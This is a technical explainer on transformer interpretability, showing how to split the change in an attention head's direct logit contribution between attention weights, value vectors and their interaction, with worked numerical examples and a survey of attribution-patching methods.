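# Attention Patterns or Value Outputs: Which Part of an Attention Head Changes a Prediction

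## How an attention head adds to a prediction

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) work on each position separately. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, and each contains a dozen or more attention heads that run in parallel. A head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, computes a vector from each of those positions, and adds up the vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

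When a model's answer changes from one prompt to another, a head may have contributed because its attention weights changed or because the value vectors they multiply changed. Separating these two causes takes some algebra, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) put in the form that most later work uses.

### The residual stream

At each position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers, and every head and every MLP layer adds its output to it. A component can't overwrite the stream, so it can remove part of it only by adding the negative of that part. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. The stream has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head typically works with vectors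 of 64 or 128 entries.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

The final vector is a sum, and matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so every logit is also a sum. It has one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full expression. Without this property, it would make little sense to ask how much one head adds.

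### Weights and vectors

A head has three matrices that read the residual stream, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The current position supplies a query q. That position and every earlier one supply a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, where j numbers the positions. The head compares the query with each key by a dot product, scales the result by the square root of the head's width d, and applies a softmax:

zⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

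aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The weights aⱼ are the attention pattern. They sum to one, so if one position gains weight, others must lose it. Adding the same constant to every score zⱼ does not change the weights, so only the differences between scores matter. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the constant GPT-2 adds to its keys has no effect on the pattern.

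The head then computes the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, and multiplies it by an output matrix W_O, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream. In standard descriptions, the layer concatenates the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head and summing the heads' outputs gives the same result, so each head can be treated as having its own W_O and adding its output independently of the other heads.

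In this order the output matrix comes last, after the mixing. It could equally come first. Each aⱼ is a single number, and a number passes through a matrix multiplication unchanged:

(Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ) W_O = Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼW_O)

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, had already made this move for BERT, an earlier transformer. Writing xⱼ for the normalised residual stream that the head reads at position j, the head's output becomes

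output = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ, with uⱼ = xⱼW_VW_O

The vector uⱼ is the value-output vector of position j, which is what that position would add to the residual stream if the head gave it all of its attention. In practice, models apply the value and output matrices separately because the combined matrices are far larger than necessary, but the output is identical. Some models add a constant vector to every value. Because the attention weights sum to one, that constant contributes in full to the output under any pattern, so it cannot explain why two patterns produce different outputs.

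### Where a head reads and what it writes

The four matrices matter only in pairs. W_Q and W_K combine into W_QK, which sets the attention scores. W_V and W_O combine into W_OV, which turns the content of a position into what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK and OV circuits and describe the choice of source positions as "completely separable" from what the head moves. This split is still the usual starting point. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, builds a new kind of attention head around it, reasoning that people can plot and read an attention pattern while the value side stays opaque.

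A head's attention pattern is separable from its values in the sense that, once the pattern is fixed, the head's output is linear in the values. Suppose we record every attention pattern in one run of a model, then force each head to reuse its pattern in a second run. Doubling the value at one position in the second run would double that position's contribution to the head's output. In the toy models without MLP layers that Elhage and colleagues studied, freezing all the patterns made the logits a linear function of the input tokens, leaving normalisation aside. In an ordinary model, the MLP layers make the logits nonlinear even when the patterns are frozen, but each head's output is still linear in its values.

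The separation also limits what a head can do. Suppose one head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The QK part makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV part raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" when the head attends to "keep". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models.

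The two factors of aⱼuⱼ are separable but still related, because keys and values both come from the same residual stream. If an earlier layer changes the stream at some position, that position's key and value can both change. Both factors may therefore change between two prompts, so dividing the resulting change between them requires a rule, which the next section derives.

### A prompt with two labels

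The case that runs through the following sections comes from Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* They gave the model GPT2-large this prompt:

love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:

The words before the colons are demonstrations and the words after them are labels. "Bar" marks sentiment words and "foo" marks numbers. Neither label is related to its category, so the model can get the mapping only from the prompt. It predicts "foo" for "one".

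Yu and Ananiadou multiplied the vectors of one head that matters here, head 0 of layer 22, by the unembedding matrix and listed the top tokens. For the value-output vectors, these include "BAR", "Barron" and "Barrett" at the two "bar" positions, and "foo", "Foo" and "FO" at the two "foo" positions. The keys at these positions instead contain traces of the word that each label belongs to. The key at the first "bar" gives "love", "happiness" and "kisses", and the key at the last "foo" gives "two", "three" and "twelve". The query at the end of the prompt gives "one", "1" and "first". The lists are noisy (one "foo" key also yields "google" and "neigh") and come from one head on one toy prompt, but they illustrate the division of labour. The query for "one" matches keys that contain numbers, and the value-output vectors at those positions give "foo".

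### From vectors to scores

The usual measure of a model's preference between two answers is the logit difference, here the logit of "foo" minus the logit of "bar". It equals the difference in log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) gives this as a reason for using the logit difference. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) has an example from GPT-2 Small. After "A report about the Impressionists", the model gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%. The logit difference is 3.1, and e to the power 3.1 is about 22, the ratio of the two probabilities.

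The logit difference measures how far the final vector points along one direction, D, which is the "foo" column of W_U minus the "bar" column. Contributions to the logit difference therefore add. Probabilities are not additive, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that they exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere.

This measure misses anything that raises both answers equally. A head that lifts "foo" and "bar" by the same amount above the rest of the vocabulary scores zero, even if the model's prediction depends heavily on that head. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) criticises earlier work on this ground. That work explained how a model picks the right one of two names, but not how the model came to favour names in the first place.

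The dot product of a head's output with D is the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates this from the head's indirect effect, which comes from later layers that use its output. An early head may contribute almost nothing directly and still have a large effect on the prediction through those layers. The measure is often informative for late heads and is still commonly used. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a model that places digits in a grid, and finds a head that lowers a digit's logit throughout a column that already contains the digit and raises it where the digit is missing.

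Putting the head's formula into the dot product gives the expression on which the rest of the analysis depends:

contribution = Σⱼ aⱼmⱼ, with mⱼ = uⱼ · D

The value score of position j, mⱼ, is the logit difference that its value-output vector would produce at full attention. A positive score favours "foo" and a negative one favours "bar". Yu and Ananiadou call the same quantity "logit minus" and compute it both with and without the attention weight. Chughtai and colleagues use the position-by-position sum to analyse heads that recall facts. On prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they find single heads that add different contributions from the subject and from the words "country of". They caution against equating a position with the word there, because earlier layers may have moved information into it from other positions.

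### Holding the normalisation fixed

Before unembedding, the model also normalises the final vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned constant. Llama models use RMSNorm, a variant that leaves out the mean. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so one can fold it into W_U and therefore into D. The division is harder to handle because σ depends on the whole final vector, and so on every component.

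The common practice is to take σ from the run under study and treat it as an ordinary number:

contribution = (1/σ) Σⱼ aⱼmⱼ

The contributions of all components, together with a constant from the biases, then add up exactly to the logit difference that the model produced. (Each head also reads its input through a normalisation, but value-output vectors computed from a recorded run already include it.)

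A head's frozen-σ contribution can differ from the effect of removing the head, because removal also changes σ, which rescales everything else. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for the heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of text. They subtracted each head's output from the final vector, recomputed σ, and compared the result with the frozen-σ figure. On average the two differed by 49% of the size of the removal effect. In a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, the discrepancy was zero. The frozen-σ figure is therefore a sound way to divide up a logit difference but a rather poor estimate of the effect of removing a head. The value of σ also varies a little from prompt to prompt, as Chughtai and colleagues note, so a comparison of two runs has to either use one σ for both or count the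 change in σ separately.

### Explaining a level and explaining a change

Why this head favours "bar" is a different question from why it favours "bar" more than before. The first is about the size of the head's contribution in a single run, and the second is about how that contribution changes between two runs. People often answer one with evidence for the other.

A second prompt differs from the first only in its last word, which is "happy" instead of "one". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the value-output vectors at the four label positions are identical in both runs. The following numbers are invented, for a head that puts no attention weight outside those four positions.

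| Position | Value score (both runs) | Weight, ending "one:" | Weight, ending "happy:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| first "bar" | −3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| second "bar" | −3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| first "foo" | −1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| second "foo" | −1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With σ set to one, the head contributes −1.4 in the first run and −2.6 in the second. It favours "bar" in the first run because its value scores are all negative. Any pattern over these positions would give a contribution between −1 and −3. The actual pattern puts most of its weight on the "foo" positions, which only weakens the preference for "bar". The drop of 1.2 between the runs comes entirely from the pattern, since the value scores did not change. Someone who inspected only the first run would wrongly attribute this drop to the values.

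An explanation of a change is also specific to the pair of prompts being compared. Swapping the last word cannot change the label vectors. Yu and Ananiadou's main comparison reverses the labels in the demonstrations, so both the attention weights and the label vectors can change. Its result also depends on whether positions are matched by their place in the prompt or by their label. They made both comparisons on the same heads and got different results.

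## The algebra of dividing a change between weights and values

When both the attention weights and the value scores differ between two prompts, dividing the change in a head's direct contribution into a part from the weights and a part from the values requires a little algebra and one choice that the algebra doesn't determine.

One run, called old, has weights aⱼ and value scores mⱼ, and the other, called new, has a′ⱼ and m′ⱼ. The differences, new minus old, are Δaⱼ and Δmⱼ. The value scores here already include the division by σ, with the same σ for both runs.

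### Three terms

Write each new quantity as the old one plus its difference, multiply out, and subtract the old contribution:

change = Σⱼ Δaⱼmⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼΔmⱼ + Σⱼ ΔaⱼΔmⱼ

From left to right, these are the pattern term, the value term and the interaction term. The pattern term is the change that the new weights would cause if the value scores had stayed the same. The value term is the change that the new value scores would cause under the old weights. The interaction term is the remainder, and only positions where both the weight and the value score changed contribute to it. The equation is exact for changes of any size.

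Take an invented head that reads three positions. Its weights go from (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and its value scores go from (2.0, −1.5, 0) to (2.2, −1.8, 0). The contribution falls from 1.05 to −0.46, so the head now favours the other answer. The drop of 1.51 divides like this:

| Position | Δa | Δm | Pattern term | Value term | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.80 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
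| 2 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.60 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | −1.40 | +0.09 | −0.20 |

The head moved 0.4 of its attention from position 1 to position 2. With the old values, the scores of those two positions were 3.5 apart, so this shift lowers the head's score by 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.40. With the new values they are 4.0 apart, and the extra 0.5 lowers the head's score by another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. This additional 0.20 is the interaction. It requires both the change in weights, which moved the attention, and the change in values, which widened the gap.

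An interaction is negative, as here, when attention moves towards positions whose value scores fell relative to the others, and positive when those scores rose. The interaction is zero if every score rises by the same amount, because the weight changes sum to zero. It is also zero if either the weights or the values stay the same, as with the two prompts ending in "one:" and "happy:", where the label vectors could not change.

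### The order of the changes

Many analyses report only two terms, which means that the interaction has to go somewhere. Suppose the pattern changes first and the values follow. The pattern term is then −1.40, as before, but the value scores change when the new weights are already in place:

change = Σⱼ Δaⱼmⱼ + Σⱼ a′ⱼΔmⱼ

The second sum, the old value term plus the interaction, is −0.11. If the values change first instead, the value term is +0.09 and the pattern term includes the interaction, which makes it −1.60.

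| Split | Pattern | Values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three terms | −1.40 | +0.09 | −0.20 |
| Pattern changes first | −1.40 | −0.11 | |
| Values change first | −1.60 | +0.09 | |
| Midpoint | −1.50 | −0.01 | |

For the same head and the same two prompts, the change in values can help or hurt the first answer, depending on which attention weights we use to measure it. Under the old weights, most of the relevant attention is on position 1, whose score rose, so the new values help. Under the new weights, most of it is on position 2, whose score fell, so they hurt. A report of the sign of "the value effect" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the weights used.

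In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to concept vectors injected into a model and include the interaction in the value term. They state this choice and warn that in their analogous split of attention scores into queries and keys, the cross term is not negligible in one of their three models. Removing the value term reduced the number of correct answers more than removing the pattern term did, but some of that reduction may come from the interaction.

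The midpoint split avoids choosing an order. It measures each factor's change at the average of the other factor's two levels:

pattern = Σⱼ Δaⱼ(mⱼ + m′ⱼ)/2

values = Σⱼ Δmⱼ(aⱼ + a′ⱼ)/2

Each formula gives its original term plus half of the interaction, so the two results add up to the full change. In the example, the results are −1.50 and −0.01.

For two factors this is also the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants. Each participant's share is the amount it adds when participants join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining. Two factors have only two orders, which are the middle rows of the table. The average of −1.40 and −1.60 is −1.50, and the average of −0.11 and +0.09 is −0.01.

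The advantage of the midpoint split is that the sizes of the shares don't depend on which run counts as old. Swapping the runs only reverses the signs. Under the pattern-first rule, swapping them changes the size of the pattern term from 1.40 to 1.60. The disadvantage is that the midpoint corresponds to no run of the model. The change in value scores moved the contribution by about 0.1, up or down depending on the pattern, but these effects nearly cancel in the midpoint value share of −0.01, so the value scores seem barely to matter. It is safer to report all three terms, with the midpoint shares as a summary if one is needed.

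### Which positions account for the pattern term

The total pattern term is more reliable than its breakdown by position. Adding a constant c to every value score changes position j's entry by cΔaⱼ but leaves the total unchanged, because the weight changes sum to zero.

With c = 1.5, the old value scores in the example become (3.5, 0, 1.5), and the pattern term is −1.40 at position 1 and zero at position 2. With c = −2, the scores become (0, −3.5, −2), and the pattern term is zero at position 1 and −1.40 at position 2. The total is −1.40 in both cases. A reader of the first version would conclude that the head's contribution changed because it stopped attending to position 1, while a reader of the second would conclude that it changed because the head started attending to position 2.

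Such constants occur in real heads, either from the constant vector that some models add to every value or from anything else that the value-output vectors share along the logit-difference direction. Centring the scores, by subtracting a baseline that shifts by the same amount, removes the constant. A natural baseline is the head's contribution C, the attention-weighted average of the value scores. In the example, C is 1.05 in the old run, and the centred entries are −0.38 for position 1 and −1.02 for position 2.

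Centring removes the dependence on the constant, but the result still depends on the choice of baseline. Subtracting the plain average of the three scores, for example, would give −0.73 and −0.67. The model determines only that 0.4 of attention moved across a gap of 3.5, so how the resulting change is divided between the position the attention left and the one it reached depends on the baseline. With the midpoint split, the average of the old and new contributions is a baseline that treats both runs alike, and it gives −0.72 and −0.78.

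A constant added to the value scores only in the new run raises the value term by exactly that constant and leaves the pattern and interaction totals unchanged, so a uniform shift in those scores counts as a value change in every order.

### From weights to scores

A head cannot change one weight alone, because the softmax computes all of them together from the scores zⱼ. To find the effect of a small change in a score, start with the derivatives of the softmax:

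∂aⱼ/∂zⱼ = aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)

∂aₖ/∂zⱼ = −aₖaⱼ for every other position k

Multiply each derivative by the value score of its position and add them up. The term aⱼmⱼ appears once, and everything else combines into −aⱼ times the head's whole contribution:

∂C/∂zⱼ = aⱼmⱼ − aⱼ Σₖ aₖmₖ = aⱼ(mⱼ − C)

The gradient for a score is therefore the position's weight times the amount by which its value score exceeds the head's current contribution. This produces the centring from above automatically. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity in vector form, with the head's average value vector in place of C. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a sum over pairs, aⱼ Σₖ aₖ(mⱼ − mₖ), which is equal because the weights sum to one.

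For the invented head, the gradients are:

| Position | Old run (C = 1.05) | New run (C = −0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.570 | 0.532 |
| 2 | −0.255 | −0.670 |
| 3 | −0.315 | 0.138 |

Each column sums to zero because adding the same constant to every attention score doesn't change the attention weights. Position 3 has a value score of zero in both runs, but raising its attention score lowers the contribution in the old run and raises it in the new one. This is because the added attention comes from the other positions, whose total contribution is positive in the old run and negative in the new one.

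These gradients hold for small changes. Testing them on the actual change requires the changes in the scores. Zou and colleagues show that a new weight is proportional to the old weight times e raised to the change in its score, so the logarithm of the ratio of new to old weight gives the score change, up to a constant shared by all positions. Relative to position 3, the score of position 1 fell by 1.10 (the logarithm of 0.6/0.2) and that of position 2 rose by 1.61 (the logarithm of 0.5/0.1). Multiplying these changes by the gradients of the old run gives an estimate of −1.04 for the pattern term. The true value is −1.40, so the estimate misses about a quarter of it, even though no weight in this head was near zero or one.

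### Attribution patching and the saturated softmax

Estimates of this sort matter because exact measurements are expensive. Activation patching replaces one activation in a run with its counterpart from another run and recomputes the output, which takes a forward pass for every activation. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to try, by the count of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. A faster method, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced for language models, estimates every patch at once:

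estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) · gradient

The approximation uses the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation, computed in the run that receives the patch. It requires two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda found it decent for small activations such as head outputs but bad for whole residual streams, and recommended it for generating hypotheses to check by other means.

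The term that attribution patching returns depends on which activation one patches. The direct contribution is linear in the weights when the values are fixed, and its gradient with respect to aⱼ is mⱼ. Attribution patching of the weights therefore returns the pattern term exactly, −1.40 in the example. Likewise, attribution patching of the value vectors returns the value term exactly, +0.09. These sum to −1.31, and the remaining −0.20 is the interaction, which cannot be detected by varying one activation while holding the others fixed.

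The estimate can be misleading when the patched activation is a score, a query or a key, because it then has to pass through the softmax, which is nearly flat where a weight is close to zero or one. In the formula aⱼ(mⱼ − C), the first factor is tiny when the weight aⱼ is near zero, and the second is tiny when aⱼ is near one, because C is then almost equal to mⱼ. When attention is saturated in this way, the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change in the score would redirect the head's attention.

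In a head with two positions, attention weights of 0.999 and 0.001, and value scores of 2.0 and −1.5, the gradient of the head's contribution with respect to the second attention score is −0.0035. If a patch raises that attention score by 10, the gradient estimate of the change is −0.035. The second weight actually climbs to 0.957 and the contribution falls by 3.34, so the estimate captures about 1% of the effect. As the attention score rises, the weight changes little at first and then very quickly. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that the score must rise by about log(1/α) before a small weight α becomes large. For a weight of 0.001 that is 6.9, which brings this head to an even split. The same paper notes that an intervention trained to change the output can push a score that far in cases where ordinary patching does not.

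The gradient can also overestimate the effect. If the two weights start at 0.5 each, where the softmax is steepest, the gradient predicts a fall of 8.75 for the same change of 10. The true fall is 1.75, because a weight cannot exceed one. Overestimates do less damage in practice than underestimates, because people usually verify the highest-ranked components by real patching and discard the false alarms, but rarely recheck the lowest-ranked ones.

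Kramár and colleagues corrected the saturation problem by computing the softmax step exactly and using the gradient only from there on. For a query, they combine the query from one run with the keys from the other, compute the resulting attention weights, and multiply the change in weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. For a key, the arithmetic is simpler than it looks. One key affects a single score for each query. When that score changes, the other weights all shrink or grow in the same proportion, so the estimate for position t is

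Δaₜ/(1 − aₜ) × (mₜ − C)

if the output measure is the head's direct contribution. (In general, the gradient with respect to each weight takes the place of its value score.) This is the score gradient for a change of any size. For a small change in the score, Δaₜ is about aₜ(1 − aₜ) times that change, and the formula reduces to the gradient derived above. For the saturated head it gives −3.34, the right answer. Correcting all queries and keys costs less than two extra forward passes.

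The tests used Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One pair of prompts asked which country a city is in, with Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. In the largest model, ordinary attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far too low, often when the patch changed the attention weights substantially. The softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement on that pair. The full method, AtP*, adds a second correction for cases where a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers, so that a small error in estimating either one hides the component's total effect. That correction repeats the backward pass with one layer's gradient set to zero each time.

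The evidence for AtP* has two gaps when the method is used to divide a change between weights and values. The experiments compared rankings without checking whether the estimated sizes were right, but a statement such as "the pattern accounts for 90% of the change" is about sizes. The results also depended on the direction of the patch. On prompts where the correct answer is one of two names, AtP* did notably worse when activations from the original prompt were inserted into a run on the altered prompt than when they were patched in the other direction, and the paper has no satisfactory explanation for this.

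### Later corrections

Most later work improves on the single gradient by taking several gradients or a second derivative. The EAP-IG method averages gradients along a straight line between the input embeddings of the two prompts.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that a gradient taken at the original prompt underestimates the effect of an important component when the output barely responds to small changes around that prompt. In the saturated head, using five gradients spaced evenly along the change in score gives an estimate of −3.37, within 1% of the true value.

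If the weights and value scores themselves move in a straight line from old to new, the average gradient with respect to aⱼ is (mⱼ + m′ⱼ)/2. Multiplying this by Δaⱼ and summing over j gives the midpoint pattern term, so averaging gradients this way shares the interaction equally. EAP-IG instead moves the input embeddings in a straight line, and the weights and scores inside the model then follow curves. Its shares may therefore differ from the midpoint ones, and its steps may bunch up in flat stretches of the softmax. *EAP-GP* (2025) reports that saturation still affects EAP-IG for this reason, and replaces the straight line with a path that adapts to the model to avoid the flat regions.

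Edin and colleagues handle products differently, by halving the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, including attention weights and values. For example, they multiply a query 4X by a key 5X. At X = 3 the product is 180, so setting X to zero changes it by 180. The gradient-based estimate of that change is 360, because it counts X once through the query and once through the key, and halving the gradient corrects it to 180. They credit the rule to Achtibat and colleagues, who justified it with Shapley values.

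The halving rule is exact when the comparison is with zero, but less suitable for comparing two real runs. If X goes from 3 to 2 in the same illustration, the product falls by 100. The gradient at 3 predicts a fall of 120, and halving that gives 60, which is further from the true value. Averaging the gradients at the two ends (120 and 80) gives exactly 100.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use a second derivative to estimate the error of attribution patching. They split the error into a term that depends on curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes along the patch, and a smaller remainder. Computing the curvature term takes one additional backward pass. Dividing the size of this term by that of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a score near or above one means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the curvature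 correction in five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

Their reliability score is about 5 when applied to the score in the saturated head, so it would correctly flag the estimate. The one-step correction would still not fix the estimate, because the curvature is also close to zero where the softmax is flat.

| Method, for the saturated head | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| One gradient | −0.03 |
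| One gradient plus curvature term | −0.21 |
| Five gradients, averaged | −3.37 |
| Curvature correction in five steps | −3.47 |
| Softmax recomputed | −3.34 |
| True change | −3.34 |

Recomputing the softmax removes the approximation error only at the softmax step. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the layers after the patched component. Across three model families, they found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, with almost no correlation between the two. Their detailed argument concerns MLP neurons, for which local curvature gives only an approximation, whereas recomputing the softmax is exact. But AtP* still treats the later layers as linear. This does not affect a head's direct contribution, because no nonlinear step follows when σ is fixed.

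Edin and colleagues also describe a case where the gradient is zero and a better approximation would still give zero. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to positions with value scores of 1, 1 and 0. Its contribution is 1, and the gradient for either of the first two attention scores is 0.5 × (1 − 1), which is zero. Removing either attention score has no effect, because the attention moves to a position with the same value. Removing both moves the attention to the third position, and the contribution drops to zero. They call this attention self-repair. Their remedy flattens the softmax during the backward pass, so that the gradient resembles the effect of changing several attention scores together. The pattern term for a pair of actual runs does not need this remedy, because it uses the full change in weights. If both attention scores fall, the term correctly comes to −1.

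### What the split assumes

The division depends on which position in the new run is paired with each position in the old run. In the three-position example, suppose the first position of each run is matched with the second position of the other, as one might do if two labels had traded places. The new weights, listed in the order of the old positions, become (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and the new value scores become (−1.8, 2.2, 0). The contributions are still 1.05 and −0.46, but the pattern term is now −0.35, the value term −1.91 and the interaction +0.75. At the midpoint, the pattern accounts for +0.03 of the change and the values for −1.54. The original pairing attributed almost all of the change to the pattern, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

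Both pairings are valid. Matching by place tests whether the head attended to different slots in the prompt, while matching by label tests whether it attended to different labels. This is why Yu and Ananiadou's two comparisons of the same heads could give different results. If a token in one prompt has no counterpart in the other, its weight in the other run is zero. Its value score there is undefined, so the analyst has to choose one. Using the same score for both runs attributes the token's whole effect to the attention pattern.

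The split also requires the same σ for the final normalisation in both runs. If σ differs, 1/σ is a further factor, and one can apply the midpoint rule to it first. Suppose σ rises from 1 to 1.1 in the original example, with the value scores now taken before dividing by σ. The new contribution becomes −0.42 and the total change −1.47, of which −0.03 comes from the normalisation and −1.44 from the weights and value scores together. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also counts the final LayerNorm as a separate source, but it divides up a token's probability rather than a logit difference. The LayerNorm's share is the probability after the LayerNorm minus the probability that the model's last layer would give without it.

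Fixing the divisor σ can also improve an estimate of a patch's effect, depending on the patch. In a toy model consisting only of a normalisation, Kramár and colleagues found that fixing σ helped when the patched vector had the same length as the original or pointed more than 60 degrees away from it, and mostly hurt when the two vectors were close. A single head usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so they expected fixing σ to help mainly with patches of the whole stream. Edin and colleagues do fix σ, and found that combining this with halving the gradients brought much larger gains than either change alone. They wanted to estimate the effect of changing several components at once, for which σ's adjustment to any one of them is a distraction.

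Finally, some architectures multiply a head's output by a gate, a number or vector that the model computes from the current position. With a single number g as the gate, the contribution is g Σⱼ aⱼmⱼ, and three factors can change. There are now six possible orders, and the Shapley share of the pattern is

Σⱼ Δaⱼ(2gmⱼ + g′mⱼ + gm′ⱼ + 2g′m′ⱼ)/6

The shares of the values and the gate have the same form. Measuring each factor's change at the midpoints of the other two is no longer exact, because it leaves out a quarter of the product of all three changes. If the gate in the original example falls from 1 to 0.5, the contribution goes from 1.05 to −0.23. The pattern accounts for 1.12 of this 1.28 drop, the gate for 0.16 and the values for almost nothing. When the gate is a vector, it multiplies each entry of the value vectors separately, so one has to recompute the value scores for each combination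 of old and new gate.

Jantsch and colleagues face the same problem in MLP layers, where many current models multiply one projection of the input by a gate. They split the credit between the two paths in proportions that sum to one, and do the same for the query, key and value paths of an attention head. The user chooses these proportions, whereas the Shapley shares are determined by the two runs. Their treatment of the softmax is also inexact, for the sake of stability, so the scores need not add up to the logit.

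## What the weight matrices show before any prompt is run

Dividing a change into pattern, value and interaction terms requires activations from two runs. But a head's matrices are fixed after training, so anyone with the model's weights can read them without choosing a prompt.

### Two tables of tokens

W_OV turns one residual-stream vector into another, and its entries mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues made the matrix readable by placing it between the embedding matrix W_E, which has one row per token, and the unembedding matrix:

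OV table = W_E W_OV W_U

The result has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "foo" lists what the head would add to each token's logit if it gave all its attention to a position that held "foo" and nothing else. Ignoring normalisation, the value score of such a position is the "foo" entry in that row minus the "bar" entry.

For attention, W_QK goes between two copies of the embedding:

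QK table = W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ

Here the row is the current token, the column is an earlier token, and the entry is the attention score before scaling. In one toy model, the two tables together show a head that attends from "K" back to "Israel" and raises "nes", which continues the word "Knesset". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so people either search for the largest entries or compute a summary of the table.

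Entries in different rows of the QK table aren't comparable. A token with a score of 5 gets nearly all the attention if the other tokens in the prompt score 0, and almost none if one of them scores 12.

The QK table is also incomplete, even in the first layer, because attention depends on position as well as on tokens. Kamoda and colleagues split the first-layer attention scores of GPT-2 into six terms, covering tokens, positions and their mixtures. The token term gives high scores to parts of the same word or name. For example, "iens" scores highest with " sap", and " Jackson" scores high with " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". The position terms favour nearby tokens, so the token table alone overstates the attention to a matching token far back in the text.

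In later layers the residual stream no longer resembles the embedding. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues deleted the original embedding from GPT-2 Small's residual stream after the first MLP layer, and the model's average loss fell from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore replaced W_E in their tables with that layer's output for each token on its own, which they call the effective embedding. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) builds its OV tables in the same way.

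### The copying score

A head copies if attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Those effects lie on the diagonal of the OV table, but Elhage and colleagues summarised the table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue λ is the multiple. If λ is positive, the tokens in that combination raise one another's logits as a group. The copying score is

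copying score = Σᵢ λᵢ / Σᵢ |λᵢ|

A head's copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues of its token-to-logit matrix divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it runs from −1 to 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the matrix's diagonal, so the score has the same sign as the average effect of a token on its own logit. In a one-layer model, 10 of 12 heads were significantly copying by this measure.

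An average can hide exceptions. Take an invented vocabulary of two tokens:

| Attended token | Effect on logit of A | Effect on logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +4 |

The table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, so its copying score is 1, the highest possible, even though attending to A lowers A's logit. Elhage and colleagues knew such tables exist and treated the score as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

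The same formula applied to a QK table measures matching, the tendency of tokens to attend to copies of themselves. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) reports a value of −0.65 for the QK matrix of one head in a tiny two-head model and calls it a "fraction of positive eigenvalues", although a fraction can't be negative. The copying score and the fraction of positive eigenvalues can differ. With eigenvalues of 5, −1, −1 and −1, both are 0.25, but replacing 5 with 50 raises the score to 0.89 and leaves the fraction unchanged.

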